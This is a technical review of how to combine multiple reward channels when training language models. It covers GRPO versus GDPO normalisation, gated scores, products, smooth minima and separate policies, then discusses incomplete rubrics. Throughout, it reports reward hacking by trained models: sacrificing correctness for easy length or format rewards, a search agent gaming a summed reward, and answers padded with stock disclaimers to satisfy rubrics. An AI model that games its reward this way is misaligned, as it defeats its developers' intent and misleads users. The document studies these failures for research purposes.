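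## Training on separate channels or on one gated score

Researchers disagree about whether developers who split a score into channels should also pass those channels separately to the training algorithm. Some favour this because a total hides which qualities an answer had. Others favour a single number in which good behaviour earns nothing unless the answer is also correct. Both sides want to prevent cases like the three-channel example, where a gain in format outweighed losses in correctness and grounding.

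### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Much of the argument concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The advantage of answer $j$ is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_j$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If every answer has the same reward, the formula is undefined, and programs set all the advantages to zero.

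*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding several rewards together before normalising them loses information. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail channels, and each answer's advantage is its total reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. If one answer passes neither channel and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the better answer passes both channels, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and 1. Training therefore pushes the model just as strongly towards an answer that passes one channel as towards one that passes both.

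Their method, GDPO, normalises each channel and then adds the results. When one answer passes both channels and the other passes neither, each channel gives the first answer 1 and the second −1, so the sums are 2 and −2. When the answers differ on only one channel, the tied channel adds nothing, and the sums are 1 and −1. (Liu and colleagues report 0.7071 and 1.4142 instead of 1 and 2 because they use the sample standard deviation, which is noticeably larger than the population standard deviation in small groups.) A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that adding channels does not make the updates larger.

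The order of these steps also determines whether weights have any effect. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and behaviour a weight of 0.1, and both answers to a hard question are wrong. If their behaviour scores are 0.9 and 0.1, their totals are 0.09 and 0.01, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1 and −1. Despite its small weight, behaviour moves the model as strongly as correctness would if one answer were right. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so the advantages would be 0.1 and −0.1 before the batch step.

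Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *BalCapRLa* for rewards that can take any value. When GRPO receives a sum of rewards, an answer's advantage depends only on its total, regardless of which rewards contributed to it. This is a problem only if the designer guessed the weights.

GDPO partly replaces those weights with its own. In a group of 16 answers, the difference between a pass and a fail is 2 on a channel that 8 answers pass, but 4.1 on a channel that only one passes. The relative weight of the channels therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and a rare success counts for more whether or not it matters more. GDPO also misses some distinctions. Liu and colleagues say that three answers scoring (1, 1, 0) on one channel and (0, 0, 1) on the other would get non-zero advantages, but under their formula the two channels cancel exactly.

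Ties cause a related problem in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to care for simulated dementia patients. Part of the reward is the change in a patient's distress after each remark, which is often zero. If one of eight conversations lowers distress by a step and the other seven leave it unchanged, normalising gives the first an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38 each, as though they had done badly. To avoid this, the paper uses ranks scaled from −1 to 1. In this example the ranks give 1 and −0.14, which shrinks the penalty on the tied conversations but does not remove it.

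### Experiments with separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In the first, small models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. In the second, models solved math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the third, a model wrote programs, with one reward for passing tests and another for correct answers that stayed within the same limit. Some runs added a reward for code that ran without errors. The table shows results from the first two tasks. AIME is a difficult math competition.

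| | Untrained | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Correct format, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool-calling accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Correct format, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

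The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, GRPO in 4, and they tied in one. GDPO's answers broke the length limit less often in all 15. In coding with two rewards, GDPO's programs had test pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher on each of four benchmarks. With the third reward added, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer programs with errors and fewer overlong answers on all four.

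Under both methods, the models traded correctness for the length reward. All six trained models scored lower on AIME than the models they started from, because the untrained models had exceeded the 4,000-token limit on 71 to 92 per cent of their answers. Models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy in meeting the limit than those trained with the other method. During training, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness dropped.

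A simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues tried this on the tool-calling task, also over five runs, and the model never learned the format. Its accuracy was 29.3 per cent, slightly below that of ordinary GRPO.

Changing the weights did not reliably help either. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 points. It changed clearly only at 0.25. They conclude that training will favour a much easier reward almost regardless of its weight. They instead use a gate that gives the length reward only when the answer is correct.

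With the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the gate raised GDPO's average accuracy over the five benchmarks from 68.9 to 70.3 per cent and left GRPO's unchanged at 68.3. Using separate channels and a gate together therefore gave the best accuracy in this comparison. The share of AIME answers that were overlong also rose with the gate, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent with GDPO and from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent with GRPO.

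### The case for one gated score

The opposing case comes from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward combined two positive terms, F1 and grounding, with three penalties. F1 measures overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and grounding measures how far the retrieved passages support the answer. The penalties were for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed searches.

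Verma first added the parts together into one training score. At step 500 that score was rising, and the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 per cent of questions outside the training set. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, but the share of exactly right answers had fallen to 19.9 per cent. The agent was making only about one search per question, and its answers appeared well sourced, with grounding at about 88 per cent. At step 1,302 training collapsed, with answers running past the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

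He then multiplied the behavioural parts by a gate that opens as F1 rises:

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $B$ is grounding minus the weighted penalties. The gate $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In a later test without the gate, the run survived but did worse.

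Verma tried to improve on the gated score by normalising the channels separately. He calls his method GDPO and warns readers not to confuse it with NVIDIA's method of the same name, although both normalise each channel before adding them. None of his four versions matched the gated score. He blames correlation between the channels, because an agent that searches well also grounds its answers well and makes more searches.

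Suppose one answer is correct and grounded but took many searches, some of them repetitive, while another is wrong and ungrounded but took only one. After separate normalisation with equal weights, the correct answer scores 1 on both F1 and grounding, −1 on each of the two search penalties, and 0 on the fifth channel, where the answers tie. Its total is 0, so training favours neither answer. If the raw penalties were small, they would stay small in a raw sum, and the correct answer would score higher. Reducing the penalties' weights after normalisation would also restore the preference for the correct answer.

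This example supports only part of Verma's diagnosis. Correlated channels cancel when they pull in opposite directions, but they reinforce each other when they agree, as F1 and grounding do here. Opposition alone doesn't make the approach fail either, because correctness and brevity also competed in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and separate normalisation did better there. Elsewhere in the book, Verma says the five-part reward survived where F1 alone collapsed because its channels measure different things. Both explanations could be partly true, but he reports no measurements of the correlations that would reconcile them.

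The four failures are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Verma did not measure a best score for the first two, and the second crashed or was unstable. The third ran out of memory at about step 213. The fourth had learned nothing by about step 250, but Verma evaluated the successful gated run up to step 750. The successful run also used a separate technique to keep the model exploring. Its score is uncertain, because two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. Verma acknowledges this and claims only that the run was the best of his search agents.

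Verma's results are a good reason to distrust an ungated sum on a task like this one, but they give little reason to reject separate normalisation in general. He accepts that it may work where the channels are uncorrelated.

### Four rules on the same answers

A gate and a sum are two of several ways to turn channels into one reward. The table applies four rules to five hypothetical answers, each with a correctness score $c$ and a behaviour score $b$. The sum is $c+b$, the gate is Verma's formula with $b$ in place of $B$, and the product is $c \times b$. The smooth minimum, from Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, is a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the lowest score:

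$$R=\frac{\sum_k r_k\,e^{\beta r_k}}{\sum_k e^{\beta r_k}},\qquad \beta=-5$$

| Answer | Correctness | Behaviour | Sum | Gate | Product | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, badly behaved | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | **0.91** | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Middling on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.66 | **0.25** | **0.50** |
| Mostly wrong, well behaved | 0.2 | 0.9 | **1.10** | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
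| Wrong, well behaved | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wrong, badly behaved | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The sum gives its highest reward to a mostly wrong answer. It lets gains in behaviour offset losses in correctness at a fixed rate, here one point for one point, so it fails when behaviour is easier to improve. A weight below about 0.86 on behaviour would put the mostly right answer ahead again, but the model could still earn behaviour points on questions it cannot answer.

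The gate ranks the mostly right answer first and gives no credit for good behaviour when the answer is wrong. But because that credit rises gradually with correctness, good behaviour can still make up for some lost correctness. An answer with a correctness of 0.7 and perfect behaviour earns 1.17, more than the 1.00 for a fully correct answer with a behaviour score of zero. Liu and colleagues' all-or-nothing gate prevents this when an answer can only be right or wrong.

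A gate also removes penalties from wrong answers. Under Verma's formula, a wrong answer gets the same score after twenty searches as after one. A gate depends on the channel that opens it, so an agent that cheats the correctness test collects every gated reward as well, unless the developer counts such a pass as a failure in training too.

The product gives no channel priority. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, and the mostly wrong answer scores slightly higher than the mostly right one. A zero on any channel makes the whole product zero. Scores also shrink as channels are added, so five channels at 0.8 give a product of 0.33. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) softens the product by multiplying a reward for useful reasoning steps by factors such as $1-\lambda r$, where $r$ is the share of steps with a particular fault and $\lambda$ is below 1. Each fault then lowers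 the reward but cannot reduce it to zero.

Adishchev and colleagues chose the smooth minimum for a controller that shapes the plasma in a simulated fusion device. The controller has to track the plasma's current, density, position and boundary together, and they say a weighted sum lets it trade one target for another. With the smooth minimum, improving the worst-performing target raises the reward most. This suits a task where every target must be met, but a single noisy or unreachable channel can dominate training.

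The formula also has a flaw, which the bottom two rows show. Both answers are wrong, but the one with worse behaviour gets the higher reward. With $\beta=-5$, raising any score that is already more than 0.2 above the combined reward slightly lowers that reward. An ordinary minimum would not do this, but it would give credit only for improving the worst channel.

The smooth minimum also needs scores on comparable scales. Adishchev and colleagues convert each error $d$ into $1/(1+(d/\gamma)^2)$, which is one-half when the error equals a chosen tolerance $\gamma$. The tolerances serve much the same purpose as weights in a sum. The researchers also added a bonus of 1, outside the smooth minimum, for moving the plasma into its second phase. They intended the bonus to permit short departures from the other targets. Around the transition, the controller stretched the plasma much faster than its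 target required, which they suspect made the transition smoother. In 1,024 simulated tests, the controller reached the second phase 86 per cent of the time and held it to the end 58 per cent of the time. These results show that the smooth minimum can work, but the researchers did not compare it with another combination rule.

Some developers don't want safety traded against other channels at all. When a care conversation contains a safety violation, Song and colleagues replace its performance advantage with a fixed penalty of $-\lambda$. They say this gives any unsafe conversation a lower advantage than any safe one, but that is true only if $\lambda$ is greater than 5, because the five ranked channels can add up to −5 for a safe conversation that does badly on all of them.

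### When few answers pass the gate

A model learns little from a gated score on tasks it rarely gets right. Suppose it solves 2 per cent of its attempts at a problem, and GRPO compares 16 attempts at a time. All 16 fail in 72 per cent of groups, and if wrong answers receive zero reward, the model learns nothing from those groups. If only one answer is correct, the model still learns nothing about behaviour, because that answer's advantage is the same however well it behaved, just as totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the same advantages. The model can learn about behaviour only when at least two answers are correct, which happens in 4 per cent of groups.

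Verma gives the same warning. His gate worked because F1 gives partial credit, so the gate was at least slightly open for many answers. For harder tasks, he recommends training on examples first, adding partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues train in two stages for this reason. In the first stage, they break hard problems into sub-questions whose answers a program can check. A sub-answer earns credit only if all earlier ones are right, so the model cannot gain by guessing the later ones. In the second stage, they return to the original problems and gate the score, so that wrong answers earn nothing and a language-model judge scores the reasoning behind correct ones.

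| Qwen3-8B, trained on DAPO-Math | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correct answers only | 55.8% | 6,936 |
| After the first stage | 65.9% | 6,948 |
| After both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 |

The first stage produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy, and the gated stage mostly made the reasoning shorter. On a second set of training problems, however, the first stage also did most of the shortening. It raised accuracy from 53.6 to 62.4 per cent, and the gated stage added another 2.4 points.

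### Training separate policies

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that the mistake is to combine rewards before training at all. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns what failing answers look like. The policies share one network and differ mainly in a short learned prefix. When the model writes an answer, PRISM combines the policies' scores for each possible next token:

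$$z^*=\sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+-\gamma z^-$$

Here $z_k^+$ is the score from the policy for reward $k$, $z^-$ is the score from the negative policy, and $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ are weights. A developer can change these weights without retraining. For example, raising the weight on the format policy from 0.25 to 0.55 gave the best format score of three settings on a tool-calling test.

Liang and colleagues also ran the other methods on the same tasks, so their paper is a useful comparison of combination rules. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both correct and in the required format on two sets of science questions. GPQA is the harder set.

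| | GRPO on the sum | GRPO on the product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 54.0 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 68.5 |
| ScienceQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| ScienceQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 6.3 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.2 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

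PRISM leads in every row, but the margin is wide only for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which had never used the required format before training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports an overall lead of 8.0 points, but one of the averages behind that figure does not match its components. Correcting it reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

The ranking of the other three methods varies with the task. On tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO produced the correct format 93.8 per cent of the time, against 64.4 per cent for the sum, a much larger gap than Liu and colleagues found with the same model. On tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, the sum, the product and GDPO were almost indistinguishable.

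Separate policies did not eliminate trade-offs between channels either. On GPQA, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B answered 33.9 per cent of questions correctly. PRISM raised its format score from 48 to 88 per cent, but accuracy fell to 31.9 per cent. The other methods lost more accuracy, ending between 28.8 and 29.9 per cent. Someone must still choose the weights, and memory and computation grow with the number of rewards. A flawed grader could also do more harm with separate policies, because the policy for its channel learns from no other reward.

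### Logging the channels under any rule

A developer can record each channel separately, whichever of these rules turns the channels into a reward. Liu and colleagues plotted the length reward and correctness separately, even for the runs in which GRPO received only their sum, so they could see the length reward rise while correctness fell. They also tracked the length of the longest answer in each batch, which was not part of any reward. Under GRPO, this maximum length began to rise sharply after about 400 steps, even though the length reward was still nearly perfect.

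Ye and colleagues' results on image captions show the value of measuring several qualities of a finished model. CapRL-3B, an earlier captioning model, scored 82.6 on a test of how useful captions are for answering questions, up from its starting model's 70.0. But its score when its captions were compared with other models' captions fell from −34.0 to −50.6, and its average caption grew from 131 to 403 tokens. Ye and colleagues' model, trained on three separately normalised rewards, improved on both tests, to 75.0 and −3.8.

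In Verma's failed runs, the number of searching and reading steps per question jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell. He now treats 1.5 times the normal number as a warning, but calls this a rule of thumb for his own runs. Liu, Xu and colleagues do not use their measures of reasoning quality in training, so the model gets no reward for exploiting them. But those measures use the same categories of reasoning step as the second-stage reward, so some of the improvement in them only reflects what training rewarded.

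Developers need to save the channels before they combine them. The well-behaved wrong answer in the table and the badly behaved one both get a gated reward of zero, so nobody can recover the difference from the total.

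## Whether a list of channels can cover what matters

A log of separate channels records only the qualities that someone thought to measure. In the earlier question-answering example, the model stopped acknowledging that its documents held no answer when that was the case, and none of the three channels changed. A fourth channel would fix that case, but after each addition, training may still exploit another quality that nobody has listed.

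### Leaving terms out of a reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy is safe to optimise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total proxy reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

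A proxy and a true reward form an unhackable pair if no change from a policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. An unhackable proxy may give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward, but it never ranks them in the wrong order.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. In this setting, omissions are harmless if the omitted items together are worth no more than any single included item.

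That second proxy also fails once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans only the attic, it earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen, it earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second is much better.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every finite environment. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant, meaning that it values every policy equally, or if both rank all policies identically. The reason is that expected reward is linear in behaviour:

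$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Unless two reward functions favour exactly the same direction of change in these frequencies, some small change raises the total reward under one and lowers it under the other. A policy whose action probabilities can be adjusted freely can make that change. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

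Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so their policies are stochastic. A weighted sum of channels is therefore hackable unless it ranks policies in exactly the same order as true quality does. By this standard, a list that covers nine of ten qualities is no safer than one that covers a single quality, and a complete list with one wrong weight is also hackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is very strict, since a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one. If only finitely many policies are possible, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The theorem shows that omissions can do harm, but not how often. Skalse and colleagues also cite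 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that a proxy based on only some of the relevant features can drive true reward arbitrarily low. That result assumes that each feature brings diminishing benefits and that improving one means giving up more and more of the others.

The theorem also applies to a total, but reading the channels separately gives more information. If true quality is a weighted sum of the listed channels, with unknown positive weights, a policy that gains on some channels and loses on none must be better. Decomposition can therefore protect against wrong weights, but not against missing channels.

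### A long rubric that missed a decline

Mahmoud and colleagues' second experiment shows how much an incomplete list can miss. Their medical rubrics were long, with about 26 criteria per question. Three panel models compared answers from the policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. For the 432 questions without ties, the paper's counts give 86 and 82 per cent.

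The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows how the average ratings changed after training, on these questions and on HealthBench.

| | Medical questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
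| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Overall quality fell in all four main training runs, but less with the strong judge. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings fell by 0.95 with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one; in science, they fell by 0.31 and 1.65.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded additions. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria into those that reward the presence of something and those that reward the absence of a fault. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent. About half of the total weight was on specific assertions, such as a statement about how blood volume changes in pregnancy. Listing the facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way in which it could be misleading, bloated or false.

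The trained policy's behaviour fits this explanation. By weight, the share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, and a policy can earn those points by adding the same sentence to every answer. The trained policy's answers also became nearly three times as long.

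This evidence is correlational. Across checkpoints for the same question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01). Answers that met more criteria seem to have contained more mistakes mainly because they made more claims.

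The factual correctness rating is based on the number of errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets about 5, and one with three or four gets about 3. If an answer makes 20 claims and one is wrong, it scores about 5, but an equally accurate answer three times as long has three errors and scores about 3. Part of the fall in factual correctness may therefore come from longer answers rather than less reliable claims, although a patient could still be worse off reading three false statements than one.

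The "rubric-free" judges also used a list of sorts. They rated five named qualities, and were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Their ratings on these general qualities showed a decline that scores on 26 specific criteria had not. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on this type of rubric, but weaker evidence against lists in general.

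It also leaves the cause open. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench rubrics give absence criteria more weight, 22.5 per cent, and say this is consistent with the smaller declines there. But the policy never trained on HealthBench rubrics, so their balance can't explain why ratings made without them fell less. Adding more absence criteria may not be enough, either. Under rubric-based grading, the trained policy's score on criteria that required correct statements rose slightly, from 36.2 to 39.1 per cent, even though its factual rating fell. Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet tried changing the weights or adding negative criteria, experiments that could establish the cause.

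### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who notices that answers are too long might add a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that training may then exploit a different bias. They consider features of an answer such as length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (siding with users to please them). A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the other features are fixed. A typical correction estimates how much the reward $\tilde R$ relies on a spurious feature $\phi_i$ in a fixed set of answers, the audit data, and subtracts that amount:

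$$M_i(\tilde R)=\tilde R-g_i\,\phi_i$$

where $g_i$ is the estimated reliance. To find out what the correction did, one compares a policy $\pi$ optimised on the original reward with a policy $\pi'$ optimised on the corrected one:

$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j],\qquad \Delta J=J(\pi')-J(\pi)$$

$\Delta_j$ is the change in the average of feature $j$, and $\Delta J$ is the change in true reward. Reward bias substitution occurs when $\Delta J\le 0$ and $\Delta_j\neq 0$ for some spurious feature $j$ other than the corrected one. The full classification has six outcomes.

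| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The condition counts changes in either direction, so a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would go in the right-hand column, even though that change is welcome.

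Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it with GRPO on an open reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones, as the probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

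Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline, but how it did so is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues reason that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes the policy sound more confident. But shorter answers may also be less accurate because the model has less room to work out or explain a fact. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and the rise in confidence was small next to the 15-point fall in accuracy.

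A correlation between two biases also does not guarantee that training will switch from one to the other. In a separate study of 14,375 answers from eight models, answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after allowing for the model and the prompt. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, although this correlation gave reason to expect that a length penalty would increase it.

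Checking the corrected reward on the audit data can't reveal a substitution. Lamparth and colleagues proved that four starting policies can share the same audit data and correction yet end in four different outcomes: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Even knowing the true reward of every audited answer wouldn't distinguish the four outcomes, because the optimised policies produce answers that differ from the audited ones.

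A published length correction showed a related problem when rechecked on AlpacaEval. Across all answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

Lamparth and colleagues propose measuring the true reward and every spurious feature in the answers of both optimised policies. They prove that this identifies the outcome, but the result is true almost by definition, since the same two quantities define the outcomes. The proof also assumes access to the true reward and a complete list of spurious features. They acknowledge that with a partial list, a clean result rules out substitution only among the features measured.

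Few researchers check even a partial list of channels. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked. Twelve showed that the resulting policy had improved but did not track the other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy for two or more starting models. Following this advice requires separate channels, and the choice of channels limits what researchers can detect.

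### Predicting which qualities will suffer

Economists have long studied a similar problem with employees. In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom showed that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply their model to AI systems. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns, and the evaluation measures only some of them. For each quality, Wang and Huang define a distortion index:

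$$D_i=\begin{cases}\lambda\,\dfrac{r_i}{w_i}+(1-\lambda) & \text{if quality } i \text{ is measured}\\[2mm] 1-\lambda & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is how much the quality matters to the designers, and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by goals it already shares with the designers. All unmeasured qualities have the same index, which is the lowest, and the model predicts that the agent will neglect them most.

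Suppose four qualities are equally important, $\lambda$ is 0.6, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is to spend 25 per cent of effort on each. At first, the evaluation measures only format and correctness, and gives format twice the weight. The developer then adds a channel for admitting ignorance, with the same weight as correctness.

| | Index, two channels | Share of effort | Index, three channels | Share of effort |
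|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 26% | 1.0 | 21% |
| Format | 1.6 | 66% | 1.6 | 54% |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.4 | 4% | 1.0 | 21% |
| Brevity (never measured) | 0.4 | 4% | 0.4 | 3% |

The new channel does what the developer wanted, and total quality rises from 86 to 92 per cent of the ideal. But the extra effort comes from everything else, including brevity, which nobody measures. In this model, a longer list can raise total quality while slightly worsening the qualities it still omits.

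The example also shows an error in the paper. Wang and Huang claim that a measured quality gets more effort than it should whenever its index exceeds 1. With three channels, correctness has an index of exactly 1 but gets 21 per cent of the effort instead of its ideal 25. Format takes up so much effort that the threshold is about 1.09, so correctness would still get less than its ideal share with an index of 1.05. Whether a quality gets too much effort therefore depends on the other qualities' indexes as well as its own.

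The prediction that unmeasured qualities never get more than their ideal share holds even when some qualities are easier to improve than others. Ranking all qualities by their index requires stronger assumptions. Wang and Huang assume that all qualities are equally easy to improve, and their proof also treats them as equally important. If importance varies, a quality that matters ten times as much as another may get more effort despite a lower index. The neglect is also milder when qualities overlap, because effort spent on accuracy, for instance, may improve coherence too.

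Wang and Huang expect coverage to get worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need their own checks. If every pair does, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to check, one for each tool and one for each pair, and twenty create at least 210. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 100 of the 210. But these figures count all qualities equally, and an evaluator who picks the most important ones may lose much less than this drop in coverage.

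Wang and Huang have not tested these predictions in experiments. Their assessment procedure also begins by identifying the qualities that matter for the task, so it can warn a developer only about omitted qualities that were identified in that step.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, offers a distortion index based on Wang and Huang's theory but defines it differently. The user supplies probes, which are pairs of answers that differ in a particular quality. Each probe gets a score $c$ from 0 to 1 for how strongly the reward model distinguishes the two answers, relative to other probes. The library combines the scores for quality $d$ into a coverage figure and compares it with the best-covered quality:

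$$C(d)=1-\prod_i(1-c_{id}),\qquad D(d)=1-\frac{C(d)}{\max_{d'}C(d')}$$

If two honesty probes each score 0.5, the coverage of honesty is 0.75. If the best-covered quality has a coverage of 0.9, the index for honesty is about 0.17. A quality with no probes has an index of 1.

A high value is therefore a sign of neglect in *reward-lens*, whereas in Wang and Huang's theory, a low value is. Nadaf's index also doesn't account for how much each quality matters, so it can't show when a reward model overweights one. A quality without probes always scores 1, so a score of 1 could reflect a gap in either the reward model or the user's probes.

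Nadaf proposes a test of whether the index can predict damage before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers would deliberately leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, compute the index, train a policy on the reward model and see whether the predicted quality declines. The paper lists this experiment as still to be run.

### Revising the list and adding an overall judgement

Those who favour decomposition can reply that a list need not be complete at the start. Training may reveal what is missing, because a policy that exploits a gap produces answers that people or other models can inspect. Several methods now revise rubrics during training.

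*RARE* (2026) replaces saturated criteria with ones that check for remaining quality differences between the policy's current answers. For example, if every answer recommends seeing a doctor, a criterion for that recommendation no longer distinguishes them, and could be replaced with one that checks whether the answer stays on topic. The number of criteria and their maximum scores stay fixed, so the reward keeps the same scale. But once a criterion is removed, the reward no longer directly rewards the policy for meeting it, so the policy may stop doing so.

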